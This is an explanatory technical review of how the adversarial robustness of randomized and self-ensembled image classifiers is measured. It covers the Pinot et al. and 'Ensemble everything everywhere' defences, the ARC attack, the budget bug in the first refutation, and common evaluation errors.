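*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) describes a game between a defender who picks a classifier and an attacker who picks the perturbations. The attacker gains 1 for every mistake and loses a small amount $\lambda$ for every altered image. In this game, no deterministic classifier is the best reply to the best attack on it. The best attack on a fixed classifier takes the images of one class that lie near the decision boundary and moves them across it. This leaves a strip beside the boundary that contains only images of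 the other class, so the defender would do better to relabel the strip. But the relabelled classifier has a new boundary, and the old attack is no longer the best one against it.

Pinot and colleagues then mix the original classifier with the relabelled one. They prove that the mixture lowers the attacker's best score if the probability of choosing the original is below 1 but greater than both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. In a toy example, eight attacks succeed against the best ordinary classifier and seven against an adversarially trained one. Against the mixture, two of the eight still always succeed, while the other six and three new ones each succeed with probability 0.5, so an average of 6.5 attacks succeed.

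However, the theorem has little bearing on adversarial accuracy as usually measured. In the proof, the gain is always smaller than $\lambda$, and the standard test does not penalize the attacker for altering an image.

Pinot and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network adversarially, then trained a second in the ordinary way on adversarial images made for the first. The ensemble used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. It scored 55% under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Part of this 13-point gain came from the choice of baseline. The ensemble's first network scored 46% by itself, while the 42% came from a version chosen for its clean accuracy. An ensemble built on that version scored 52%.

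They also ran the checks that Tramèr and colleagues had recommended. Doubling the number of steps did not change the measured accuracy, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew, but the 55% was still far too high.

### Losses, logits or probabilities

To use PGD, the attacker needs a smooth substitute for expected accuracy. With only a few members, the attacker can average over all of them exactly, instead of sampling as in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The remaining choice is what to average. With two classes, and $p_i$ as the probability that member $i$ gives the true class, the members' margins enter the gradient with these weights:

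| Averaged before taking the gradient | Weight of member $i$ |
|---|---|
| Losses | $\alpha_i (1-p_i)$ |
| Logits | $\alpha_i$ |
| Probabilities | $\alpha_i\, p_i (1-p_i)$ |

As with other ensembles, averaging losses focuses the attack mostly on members that are already wrong, and averaging logits gives more weight to members with large logits. The average probability of the correct class equals expected accuracy when every member is completely certain, but its gradient is then zero.

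Pinot and colleagues averaged logits in their PGD attack. In a separate Euclidean attack, they noticed that the two networks' logits could differ greatly in size and that averaging losses sometimes worked better, so they ran both versions and kept the stronger result. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) compared the two methods on a similar ensemble and found that both failed, with almost no difference between them.

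### Two gradients that cancel

The simplest failure needs only one input. Let $d$ be the change to it, with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, and let two equally likely members have the margins

$$m_1 = 0.02 + d, \qquad m_2 = 0.02 - d .$$

At $d = 0$ both members are right and equally confident. Raising $d$ helps one exactly as much as it hurts the other, so their gradients cancel under all three kinds of averaging. PGD started at the clean image therefore never moves, and the measured accuracy is 100%. But a shift of 0.03 changes the margins to 0.05 and −0.01, which fools the second member. No shift fools both, because the margins always add up to 0.04, so the true expected accuracy is 50%.

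A random start lets the attack escape $d = 0$ if it averages losses or probabilities. Away from $d = 0$, the member with the smaller margin has more weight, so PGD keeps reducing that margin until the member fails. With averaged logits, the gradient is zero everywhere, so the attack stays where it starts and succeeds only if that point is more than 0.02 from the original, which has a probability of about 36%. Ten starts raise the probability of at least one success to about 99%. A random start would succeed by chance much less often on a real image, because random changes to 3,072 pixel values mostly cancel.

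Random starts are no help in a slightly larger example. Take two inputs with changes $d_1$ and $d_2$, and two equally likely members with margins

$$m_1 = 3\varepsilon - 3d_1 + d_2, \qquad m_2 = 3\varepsilon + d_1 - 3d_2 .$$

| Change $(d_1, d_2)$ | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | Mean margin | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,\ 0)$ | $3\varepsilon$ | $3\varepsilon$ | $3\varepsilon$ | 100% |
| $(\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon)$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | 100% |
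| $(\varepsilon,\ -\varepsilon)$ | $-\varepsilon$ | $7\varepsilon$ | $3\varepsilon$ | 50% |
| $(-\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon)$ | $7\varepsilon$ | $-\varepsilon$ | $3\varepsilon$ | 50% |

PGD on the averaged losses or logits raises both inputs from any starting point and ends at $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$. This point is the best compromise between the two members, but both still classify it correctly. An attack on either member alone would have halved the accuracy.

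In both examples, PGD has evaluated a different classifier, an ensemble that averages its members' logits. Its result of 100% would be correct for that ensemble, because the mean margin stays positive for every perturbation within the budget.

### Adaptive PGD and ARC

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove this for two-class linear members. Each step of PGD on the average loss, which they call adaptive PGD, is the same as a step of ordinary PGD against a single linear classifier whose weights are a mixture of the members' weights. That classifier may not be in the ensemble. Perdomo and Singer had already warned in 2019 that attacking the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective.

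The attack that Dbouk and Shanbhag propose, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), visits the members in turn, starting with the most probable. For each member it does the following:

1. It treats the member as linear at the current image, much as FAB does, and finds the nearest decision boundary.
2. It takes the sign direction that leads to this boundary most quickly.
3. It adds this direction to the change already built up for earlier members. If the boundary is within reach, it gives the new direction enough weight to carry the member across. It then scales the result to the step size and clips it to the budget.
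4. It computes the ensemble's exact expected accuracy and keeps the new change unless accuracy has risen.

In the two-input example, the first visit leads to $(\varepsilon, -\varepsilon)$, which fools member 1, and the second leads to $(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$, which fools member 2. Accuracy is 50% both times, which is the true value. For linear members with two classes, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if all members are right at first and some permitted change fools at least one, ARC finds a change that lowers the accuracy. They don't prove that it finds the lowest possible accuracy, and for deep networks the boundaries are only approximations.

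They rebuilt Pinot and colleagues' defence with five network architectures, choosing the probabilities that gave the highest accuracy under adaptive PGD. The robust first network ended up with a probability of about 0.9. Both attacks ran for 20 steps at 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Architecture | First network alone, PGD | Ensemble, adaptive PGD | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
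| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

ARC lowered the ensembles' measured accuracy by 14 to 20 points, leaving each one less accurate than its own first network was under PGD. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because ARC is also slightly stronger than PGD against a single network. ARC reduced the first ResNet-20's accuracy to 42.36%, which is only 1.65 points above the ensemble's accuracy under the same attack.

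Random starts made adaptive PGD weaker. On the ResNet-20 ensemble, accuracy rose from 61.10% to 62.80% with a random start and to 62.95% with ten restarts. The attack kept the perturbation with the highest average loss, which, as in the two-input example, may not cause any misclassification. If it had kept the one with the lowest expected accuracy, more restarts could not have raised the ensemble's accuracy.

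A much simpler test would have exposed the error. PGD fooled the second ResNet-20 on every image. On the 45.66% of images where the first network withstood PGD, the attacker can use the perturbation made for the second, which leaves an expected accuracy of at most 0.9. On the rest, the perturbation made for the first leaves at most 0.1. Together these give

$$0.4566 \times 0.9 + 0.5434 \times 0.1 \approx 46.5\% .$$

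The 61.10% was therefore at least 14 points too high. Running ordinary PGD on each member and keeping the better result for each image is enough to show this.

Dbouk and Shanbhag found the same problem when they turned three published DVERGE networks, which Yang and colleagues had trained to have different weaknesses, into a randomised ensemble with equal probabilities. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial images made for another, but none of those made for itself. At 8/255, the ensemble's accuracy was 43.36% under adaptive PGD, about the same as that of a single adversarially trained network of the same type, but 14.88% under ARC.

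### What random choice can gain

How much could a better randomised ensemble achieve? Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, answer this exactly for two members. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be their true adversarial accuracies, and let $q$ be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either member but never both at once. With equal probabilities, the ensemble's expected accuracy is

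$$\frac{r_1 + r_2 + q}{2} .$$

This beats the better member only if $q$ is greater than the difference between $r_1$ and $r_2$. In the one-input example, both members have zero accuracy and $q = 1$, which gives the 50% found above.

In a two-member ensemble, unequal probabilities never do better than both equal probabilities and the better member alone. Expected accuracy is linear in the first member's probability from 0 to 0.5 and again from 0.5 to 1, so its maximum must lie at 0, 0.5 or 1. Adaptive PGD gave a unique optimum at 0.9, which was already evidence that the attack was faulty. Under ARC, the best choice was to use the first network every time.

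For more members, sort them by their error under attack, so that $\eta_1 \le \eta_2 \le \dots \le \eta_M$ with $\eta_i = 1 - A_i$. Whatever the probabilities,

$$1 - \eta_M \;\le\; A_\varepsilon \;\le\; 1 - \min_{k} \frac{\eta_k}{k} .$$

The lower limit is the accuracy of the least robust member. An ensemble that averages logits has no such guarantee. The ensemble reaches the upper limit when its members' failures overlap as little as their error rates allow. For Pinot and colleagues' pair, the upper limit is 50% if the first network's accuracy is at most 46% and the second has no robustness, as in the later reconstructions. The 55% they reported was impossible under those conditions.

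Five members that each have 42% accuracy could in theory reach 88%. Real ensembles gain far less, because their members share adversarial examples. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained new members one at a time on images that attack the whole randomised ensemble, including the newest member. They then used a slightly improved ARC to measure accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Architecture | One network | Independently trained members | Members trained for the ensemble |
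|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 5 members | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1, 5 members | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18, 4 members | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

The total gain is between 3.4 and 5.4 points. Most of it comes from picking one of several adversarially trained networks at random, and the special training adds at most 1.6 points. With four members, these ensembles came within 0.1 points of deterministic ensembles trained by a comparable method. They needed as much memory but only a quarter of the computation per prediction, because only one member runs. All these figures depend on the ARC attack, so a stronger attack could reduce the gains.

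### Random members with masked gradients

ARC needs useful gradients from each member. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) studied randomised ensembles that lack them. They placed a small denoising network, the front end, before an already trained classifier and trained only the front end on attacked images, with a tiny learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. The front end barely changes the image, is fully differentiable, and has a skip connection, a shortcut that normally helps gradients flow. Even so, it masked the gradients almost completely.

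The results for ordinary ResNet-18 classifiers at 8/255, on 500 CIFAR-10 images, show how the front end and the random draw protect against different attacks:

| Model | PGD | Square | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0% | 1% | – |
| One network with front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Three networks, random draw | 2% | 76% | – |
| Three with front ends, random draw | 89% | 74% | 3% |

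The ensemble has almost no robustness, yet both PGD and Square, the part of AutoAttack that relies only on queries, fail against it. The front end stops PGD and the random draw stops Square, but neither would stop both attacks alone.

Square probably fails because it compares the model's scores before and after changing a patch. With three equally likely members, the second score comes from a different member two times out of three. A useless patch may then seem to help because the second score came from a weaker member, and a useful patch may seem to hurt the attack. The third row supports this explanation, since those networks have no front end and Square still leaves accuracy at 76%.

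The most extreme result came from classifiers that Boytsov and colleagues had first trained adversarially with a budget of 2/255. A randomised ensemble of three, each with a front end, had a clean accuracy of 94.4%. APGD with averaged gradients, followed by Square, reduced this only to 90.8% at 8/255. The best accuracy on RobustBench, which doesn't accept randomised models, was 71.1% at the time. An adaptive attack reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 18.2%. It used APGD to compute adversarial images on the classifiers without their front ends, then applied them to the complete ensemble. These images transferred well because the front ends change so little. The BPDA attack in the table also takes its gradients from the classifier without its front end.

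AutoAttack's own settings make this mistake easy. When the software detects a randomised model, it recommends a version for such models in a warning that Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss. That version contains only gradient attacks, so a user who follows the advice loses Square as a check on gradient masking.

Without front ends, AutoAttack worked well on randomised ensembles. Boytsov and colleagues combined three adversarially trained networks of very different architectures and attacked them at 8/255. Here plain PGD took each gradient from a randomly drawn member, while AutoAttack averaged over draws:

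| Training budget | Members' average, PGD | Ensemble, plain PGD | Ensemble, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30% | 64% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 47% | 67% | 42% |
| 8/255 | 52% | 64% | 47% |

Plain PGD overestimated the accuracy by at least 17 points in every row. The AutoAttack results showed no benefit from the random draw. They are below the members' average, although the true expected accuracy can't be. PGD may have overestimated the members' robustness, AutoAttack may have counted some unlucky draws as successes, or the difference may be sampling error, which is around 5 points for these figures.

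The contrast with Pinot and colleagues' defence probably comes from how the members were trained. Their second network was trained to resist the images that fool the first, so the gradients of the two point in different directions. Networks trained independently on attacked images share more weaknesses, and a step along their average gradient tends to work against all of them. Dbouk and Shanbhag saw the same pattern under the Euclidean norm in 2022: the gap between adaptive PGD and ARC was relatively small for up to eight independently trained networks.

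## What does the dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere" show?

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed an image classifier that seemed to match the most robust CIFAR-10 models without any adversarial training. AutoAttack greatly overestimated the classifier's robustness because random noise and an unusual combination rule masked the gradients. The first attack that appeared to break the defence exceeded the perturbation budget, so its result was invalid, but a corrected attack still reduced accuracy from about 62% to 11%.

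### An ensemble inside one network

The ensembles discussed so far combine several networks. This defence takes several predictions from a single network, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan call a self-ensemble.

The defence first makes four copies of the image, at 32 by 32, 16 by 16, 8 by 8 and 4 by 4 pixels. It scales them back to full size and stacks them, so the network receives twelve colour channels instead of three. Each copy also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. The idea comes from the human eye, which constantly makes small movements and so never receives quite the same image twice. In training, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1, more than six times the budget of 8/255.

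The members of the ensemble are the network's intermediate layers. A linear probe, a single extra layer, is trained to turn each intermediate layer's features into class logits. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the final prediction of ResNet152, a 152-layer network, and found that most intermediate layers still predicted the original class. Attacking an early layer caused errors mainly in other early layers, and the same pattern held for middle and late layers.

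This result is about transfer between layers, like the low transfer between DVERGE members. Each attack targeted only one layer and reduced that layer's accuracy to zero, but a white-box attacker can target many layers at once.

### CrossMax on three layers

Averaging the layers' logits would let a single layer with a very large wrong logit decide the prediction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore designed CrossMax, a rule inspired by the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. With $z^{(i)}_c$ as the logit of layer $i$ for class $c$, the rule first subtracts each layer's highest logit, then each class's highest remaining value:

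$$a^{(i)}_c = z^{(i)}_c - \max_j z^{(i)}_j, \qquad b^{(i)}_c = a^{(i)}_c - \max_m a^{(m)}_c .$$

The score $s_c$ of a class is the $k$-th highest of its values $b^{(i)}_c$. The main text of the paper uses $k = 3$ for self-ensembles and the median for ensembles of equally good networks. An outside reproduction, ETH-DISCO's *self ensembling resnet152*, uses $k = 2$ and reports a difference of 1% to 2% between the two settings.

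Take three layers, three classes and $k = 2$:

| Layer | Logits | After the first subtraction | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 3, 0) | (0, −2, −5) | (0, −2, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 5, 1) | (−1, 0, −4) | (−1, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (6, 2, 1) | (0, −4, −5) | (0, −4, −1) |

The second-highest values in the three columns on the right are 0, −2 and −1, so class 1 wins. Class 3 comes second, although every layer gave it the lowest logit.

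Only three of the nine normalised values reach the output, one per class. In a self-ensemble with 54 layers and ten classes, it would be 10 of 540. Some gradient also flows through the subtractions, which becomes clear when the three scores are written in terms of the original logits. Layers 1 and 3 tie for second place in class 3, and the formula assumes that the software picks layer 1:

$$s_1 = 0, \qquad s_2 = z^{(1)}_2 - z^{(1)}_1, \qquad s_3 = \big(z^{(1)}_3 - z^{(1)}_1\big) - \big(z^{(2)}_3 - z^{(2)}_2\big).$$

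No score can exceed 0, and class 1 keeps a score of exactly 0 as long as two layers rank it first. To change the prediction, the attacker has to stop layer 1 or layer 3 from ranking class 1 first. But the gradient of class 1's score is zero, and layer 3 receives no gradient.

The gradient also pushes mainly towards the wrong class. Class 2 would win if it gained only a little over 2 on class 1 in layer 1, because it would then lead in two of the three layers. But CrossMax gives class 3 a score closer to that of class 1, so the cross-entropy loss gives class 3 about 2.7 times as much weight as class 2. Raising class 3's score also means lowering its logit in layer 2, the layer where it trails by the least.

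If the attacker averages the logits instead, the three classes score 5.00, 3.33 and 0.67. Class 2 now has the second-highest score, and all three layers contribute to the gradient, so the attacker can use the average as a stand-in for CrossMax.

### The claimed 72%

Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned a ResNet152 that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. They reported the following results at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, all without adversarial training:

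| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Network with multi-resolution input | 89.17% | 41.44% |
| Self-ensemble of its layers | 87.14% | 53.12% |
| Network at its last three training epochs, combined | 91.06% | 67.97% |
| Three self-ensembles from separate runs, combined | 90.20% | 71.88% |

Brief training on FGSM images raised the last figure to 78.13%, above the 73.71% of the best model on RobustBench, but FGSM training can itself mask gradients. Fort and Lakshminarayanan compared the 71.88% with third place on the leaderboard, but RobustBench doesn't accept models with random components.

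Each of these evaluations used 128 test images, so 71.88% corresponds to 92 images and has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The software setting for randomised models ran only two gradient attacks and left out the Square attack. During development, Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also used the standard version with all four attacks.

The paper lists lower accuracies for the individual attacks than for the final result. After the second attack, the combination of three self-ensembles had an accuracy of 68.75%, and the plain multi-resolution network had 21.88%, about 20 points below its final figure. A likely reason is that the noise changes between predictions, so an image that fooled the network during the attack may not fool it when classified again. The final figure may then be the fairer estimate of expected accuracy on those images, but the gap suggests that many of them only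 just crossed the decision boundary.

The third row of the table should have raised suspicion. Networks from consecutive epochs of one training run are nearly the same, so they should share most of their adversarial examples. Yet combining three of them raised measured accuracy by more than 26 points, whereas combining adversarially trained networks usually changes it by a few points. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found this "somewhat surprising", but it would be expected if CrossMax made the attack weaker.

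Another experiment supports the same conclusion. It used an ensemble of ten ordinary ResNet18 networks, attacked at 4/255, half the usual budget. Accuracy was 22% with both CrossMax subtractions in the right order, 4% with neither, and 0% with the order reversed. The rise from 4% to 22% could in principle come from a better combination rule, but it could also come from gradients that are less useful to the attack.

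They did check for masking. On CIFAR-100, they took a self-ensemble with light adversarial training and replaced the $k$-th highest value with a plain average:

| Subtractions used | Second-highest value | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.88% | 40.62% |
| Both, in the order of CrossMax | 57.81% | 39.06% |

They argued that if the $k$-th highest value were masking gradients, removing it should have made accuracy collapse. However, each column is for a different classifier, and both classifiers keep the random noise. A more direct test is to compute adversarial images using the average and then try them on the classifier that uses CrossMax.

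### Readable attacks and the link to alignment

Attacks on this defence produced changes that people could understand, whereas attacks on an ordinary network usually produce something that looks like noise. Given a photograph of a pear and the target class "apple", the attack added an edge that divided the fruit into two apples. Starting from a uniform grey image, it produced recognisable pictures of the target class.

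Fort and Lakshminarayanan present this as support for their "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", under which a model is robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. The hypothesis is plausible because a robust model has to ignore the fragile patterns that people can't see. But the pear experiment took 400 steps and allowed changes of up to 128/255, sixteen times the standard budget. The pictures show the result of only one search, and a readable image at that distance doesn't rule out an unreadable adversarial example within 8/255.

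The same paper contains evidence that readable images don't require a robust model. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers at once, building the perturbation from layers of different resolutions and adding noise and random shifts at each step. The resulting images again looked like the target classes. The layered resolutions, noise and shifts made the images readable without making the classifiers more robust, and the defence builds all three into its input.

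Fort and Lakshminarayanan link robustness to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. People classify images using a function in their brains that they can't write down, so they teach it to a machine through labelled examples. The machine then agrees with people on almost every ordinary image, but an attacker who searches for disagreements finds them easily. Tests on fixed examples miss such failures. Fort and Lakshminarayanan call solving this problem for classifiers "the first step towards aligning stronger AI systems", and Fort described adversarial attacks as a "baby version" of alignment in a November 2024 lecture. The comparison is a reason to study adversarial examples whether or not this defence works.

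### The first refutation and its error

Three months after the defence appeared, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 22 November 2024) reported that an adaptive attack had reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 4% at 8/255.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan were due to present the defence as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop in December. While preparing, Fort tried to reproduce the attack with a program that tracked the size of every perturbation, and got different results. He traced the difference to an error in the attackers' code, which he describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025). Jie Zhang confirmed the error by email on 10 December, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later. Fort's note followed on 22 January 2025.

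The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each of which continued from the result of the last. In simplified form:

```
z = x
repeat 20 times:
    z = pgd(model, z, y, eps)     # clips to within eps of z, not of x
```

The PGD function itself was correct. It clipped its output to within 8/255 of the image it received. In the first round that was the original image, but from the second round on it was an image the attack had already altered, so each round could add another 8/255. The function needs both the image to start from and the original image, so that it can measure the 8/255 limit from the original.

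Fort measured how the changes added up:

| Round | Largest change measured | Largest change possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| 2 | 15.8/255 | 16/255 |
| 3 | 23.6/255 | 24/255 |
| 4 | 30.5/255 | 32/255 |
| 20 | – | 160/255 |

The notice at the head of the corrected report puts the size of the error at 10 times the budget, while Fort writes of up to 20 times. Both figures can be right, because one adversarial image in Fort's note had a largest change of 83/255, just over 10 times the budget, while 20 times is the limit after 20 rounds. The corrected report's discussion also gives that limit, as the number of rounds times 8/255.

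From the sixteenth round on, the attack could in principle have turned any image into a uniform grey square, so the 4% was not an upper bound on adversarial accuracy at 8/255. A separate check of the finished images against the originals would have revealed the error, which a test of the PGD function alone would not have done.

### The corrected attack

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues published a corrected report in 2025, with every change held to 8/255 of the original image. They attacked 100 CIFAR-10 test images and repeated the evaluation ten times, since the defence is random:

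| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD | 54.0% |
| Transfer from a version that averages the layers | 32.6% |
| With gradients averaged over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% |
| With further changes to the attack | 11.3% |
| Better of two attacks | 10.9% |

Even plain PGD did better than AutoAttack, which is normally stronger. The largest single drop in accuracy, 21.4 points, came from replacing CrossMax with an average while computing the perturbation. The original check for masking did not include this test. If CrossMax had provided real robustness, images made for the average should have transferred poorly to it.

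Averaging the gradients over several draws of the noise, which is larger than the budget, gave another 5.1 points. Evaluators had used both techniques against other defences since at least 2018.

The corrected report also includes plots of the loss surface as evidence of masking. Like a median, CrossMax makes this surface hard to climb because the slope changes abruptly whenever a different layer supplies the $k$-th highest value. Here, fresh noise at every step can also change which layer supplies it.

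The final accuracy of 10.9% was measured on 100 images, so its standard error is about 3 points. Repeating the evaluation ten times averages out the noise in the defence, but does not reduce the error from sampling only 100 images. That sampling error is small compared with the 51-point fall in accuracy on the same images. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score 10%, so little evidence remains that the tested model is robust.

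True accuracy may be even lower. The corrected report gives a pass rate of only 60% on a unit test that checks whether an attack finds adversarial examples known to exist, so the attack may also miss examples when it is used to measure accuracy.

Correcting the perturbation budget raised the measured accuracy from 4% to 11%, so the first report's main conclusion still held. But the first report hadn't established that conclusion, because its attack exceeded the allowed budget. *Position* (2025), a paper on the state of adversarial machine learning, attributes part of the slow progress even on small perturbations to non-rigorous evaluations. Both the defence's own evaluation and the first attack on it lacked rigour.

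The result is also evidence against treating readable gradients as proof of robustness. The same kind of model that produced recognisable apples and mountains lost most of its accuracy under changes of at most 8/255. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues cite a precedent in ME-Net, an earlier defence that deletes random pixels and fills them in again. Readable attacks may still reveal something about what a network has learned, but they can't replace a search for the worst permitted change.

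### Fort's larger model

Fort objects that the attackers tested a weak version of the defence, taken from a short public demonstration. For his note, he built a self-ensemble from all 54 layers of a ResNet152 and ran an adaptive attack on it, limited to 8/255. The ensemble kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a result he calls preliminary. He adds that some of the successful attacks also changed what people saw in the image.

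The 20% can't be compared with the 11% in the corrected report because the datasets, models and attacks all differ. Always giving the same answer scores only 1% on CIFAR-100, so 20% is a much better result there than on CIFAR-10. But Fort's note doesn't give the number of images or the exact attack settings, and a stronger attack could lower the figure.

Fort's figure of "more than 20%" is easier to compare with the original claims for the same dataset, CIFAR-100. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported 46.29% for a ResNet152 self-ensemble and 48.16% for three combined, against 42.67% for the best model on the leaderboard. If "more than 20%" means a little over 20%, Fort's own attack reduced accuracy to less than half of what was claimed for a similar model, far below the leaderboard's best. Both sides have therefore found that AutoAttack greatly overestimated the robustness. They still disagree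 about whether the remaining robustness is close to zero or worth building on.

The objection about the weak model is partly fair, because the corrected report tested a model that scored about 62% under AutoAttack rather than the combination of three self-ensembles behind the 72% claim. But that model doesn't look unusually weak, since it scored higher than the 53.12% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan published for a single ResNet152 self-ensemble under AutoAttack. The comparison is rough because the two evaluations used different images and perhaps different versions of AutoAttack.

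The public exchange seems to have ended there. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists Fort's publications up to 2026 and includes the defence only as a 2024 workshop paper. To settle the disagreement, someone would need to run the corrected attack on the 54-layer model, using the same images and with the budget checked independently.

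## What can make the measured accuracy too low, or two results incomparable?

The first attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere* gave too low an accuracy because its code let the perturbations exceed the budget. Other mistakes in the code, the counting or the choice of images can make a result too low, too high or incomparable with another. Even a correct attack can produce an image that no longer shows its original class.

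### Units, clipping and training mode

Most networks normalise an image before processing it. They subtract the mean $\mu$ of the training pixels and divide by their standard deviation $\sigma$, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10:

$$x_{\text{norm}} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} .$$

If the attack works on normalised values but still limits each change to 8/255, the original pixel values change by at most σ × 8/255, which is 2/255 when the standard deviation σ used for normalisation is 0.25. The attack then uses only a quarter of its budget, and the measured accuracy is too high. The evaluator can divide the budget by σ too, or make normalisation the first layer of the model so that the attack works on the scale from 0 to 1.

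The same confusion can also make the measured accuracy too low. Normalised values run from about −1.9 for black to 2.1 for white. Clipping them to between 0 and 1 raises every value darker than average to the average, so a black value rises by about 0.47 on the original scale, fifteen times the budget.

Failing to clip the attacked image to valid pixel values also makes the measured accuracy too low, because the attacker can then lower a red value of 3 to −5. This only matters for values within eight steps of 0 or 255, so the size of the error depends on how many such values the images have.

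Leaving a model in training mode can make the measured accuracy too high or too low. Many networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales features using the current batch's mean and variance in training mode and stored averages in evaluation mode. In training mode, the prediction for one image depends on the other images in its batch. Dropout, which switches off random units, also stays active. If the attack runs in training mode and the final check in evaluation mode, the attack targets a slightly different network from the one being checked and may miss adversarial examples. If both run in training mode, the result describes a different classifier from the one used in evaluation mode, and dropout may add errors.

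Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that a PGD attack updates the stored averages at every step if the network is in training mode. They are discussing attacks used for training, but the same updates during a test would change the network being tested. Comparing clean accuracy in evaluation mode before and after the attack can reveal this change.

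Checking the finished images separately catches most budget errors. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) used one script to save the adversarial images from its corrected attack to disk and a second to evaluate them on the original defence. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) also verifies numerically that the perturbations are within the limits before computing averages.

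### Images in 8 bits and the 0.031 budget

PGD with a random start can produce pixel values such as 104.37, which an ordinary image file can't store. Rounding to the nearest whole number never breaks the 8/255 limit, because both ends of each pixel's permitted interval are whole numbers, but it can undo a narrow misclassification. Accuracy measured without rounding may therefore be lower than the accuracy against an attacker who has to submit an image file. It is still valid under the usual definition of adversarial accuracy, which allows fractions. To measure accuracy on storable images, the evaluator has to round before the final classification.

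A budget of 0.031 equals 7.905 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, so the largest whole-number change it allows is 7, not the 8 that rounding would give.

RobustBench marks seven of its 99 entries as using 0.031 instead of 8/255, including the TRADES network from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). Croce and Hein list such models separately from those tested at 8/255. The convention is still in use, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which runs AutoAttack at 0.031 on face images.

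Using a budget of 0.031 instead of 8/255 inflates the result slightly. The TRADES network's accuracy falls from 84.92% on clean images to 53.08% at 0.031, an average of 4 points per 1/255. At that rate, the missing 0.095/255 would lower accuracy by about 0.4 points. The network leads one tested at the full 8/255 by only 0.24 points, so the difference in budget could change their ranking.

Pang and colleagues trained and tested TRADES networks at both budgets, giving seven comparisons with otherwise identical settings. Under AutoAttack, the networks trained and tested at 0.031 scored 0.27 points higher on average, with differences ranging from −0.32 to +0.84. For a fixed network, a smaller budget can't lower true accuracy, so the negative difference probably comes from variation between training runs.

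Training settings can matter much more than this rounding. With standard adversarial training and the same architecture, Pang and colleagues raised AutoAttack accuracy from 46.43% to 52.19% by increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0.0001 to 0.0005. Two correctly measured results may therefore be weak evidence of which training method is better if the networks also differ in such settings.

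### Counting the mistakes of a random model

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) argues that a fixed set of adversarial examples is no longer meaningful for random models, because the label given to the same image may change from draw to draw. Counting an image as fooled after a single mistake in many draws therefore makes the measured accuracy too low.

Suppose a model errs at random on 5% of draws, whatever the image. Even without an attack, the probability of at least one mistake in $n$ draws is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 64% for 20 draws and 99.4% for 100. A PGD program that checks the label after every step and stops at the first mistake would therefore report an accuracy of about 0.6% with 100 steps, even though the model is right on 95% of draws.

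The correct procedure separates the search from the test:

1. The attacker uses as many draws as needed to choose a perturbation $\delta_i$ for each image.
2. The evaluator fixes that perturbation.
3. The evaluator runs the model on $m$ fresh draws and records the share of correct predictions.
4. The average of these shares over all images is the estimate.

With $r_{ij}$ as the fresh random numbers for image $i$ and draw $j$, the estimate is

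$$\hat A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i + \delta_i;\, r_{ij}) = y_i\big].$$

In the example, this gives 95% on average for any number of draws.

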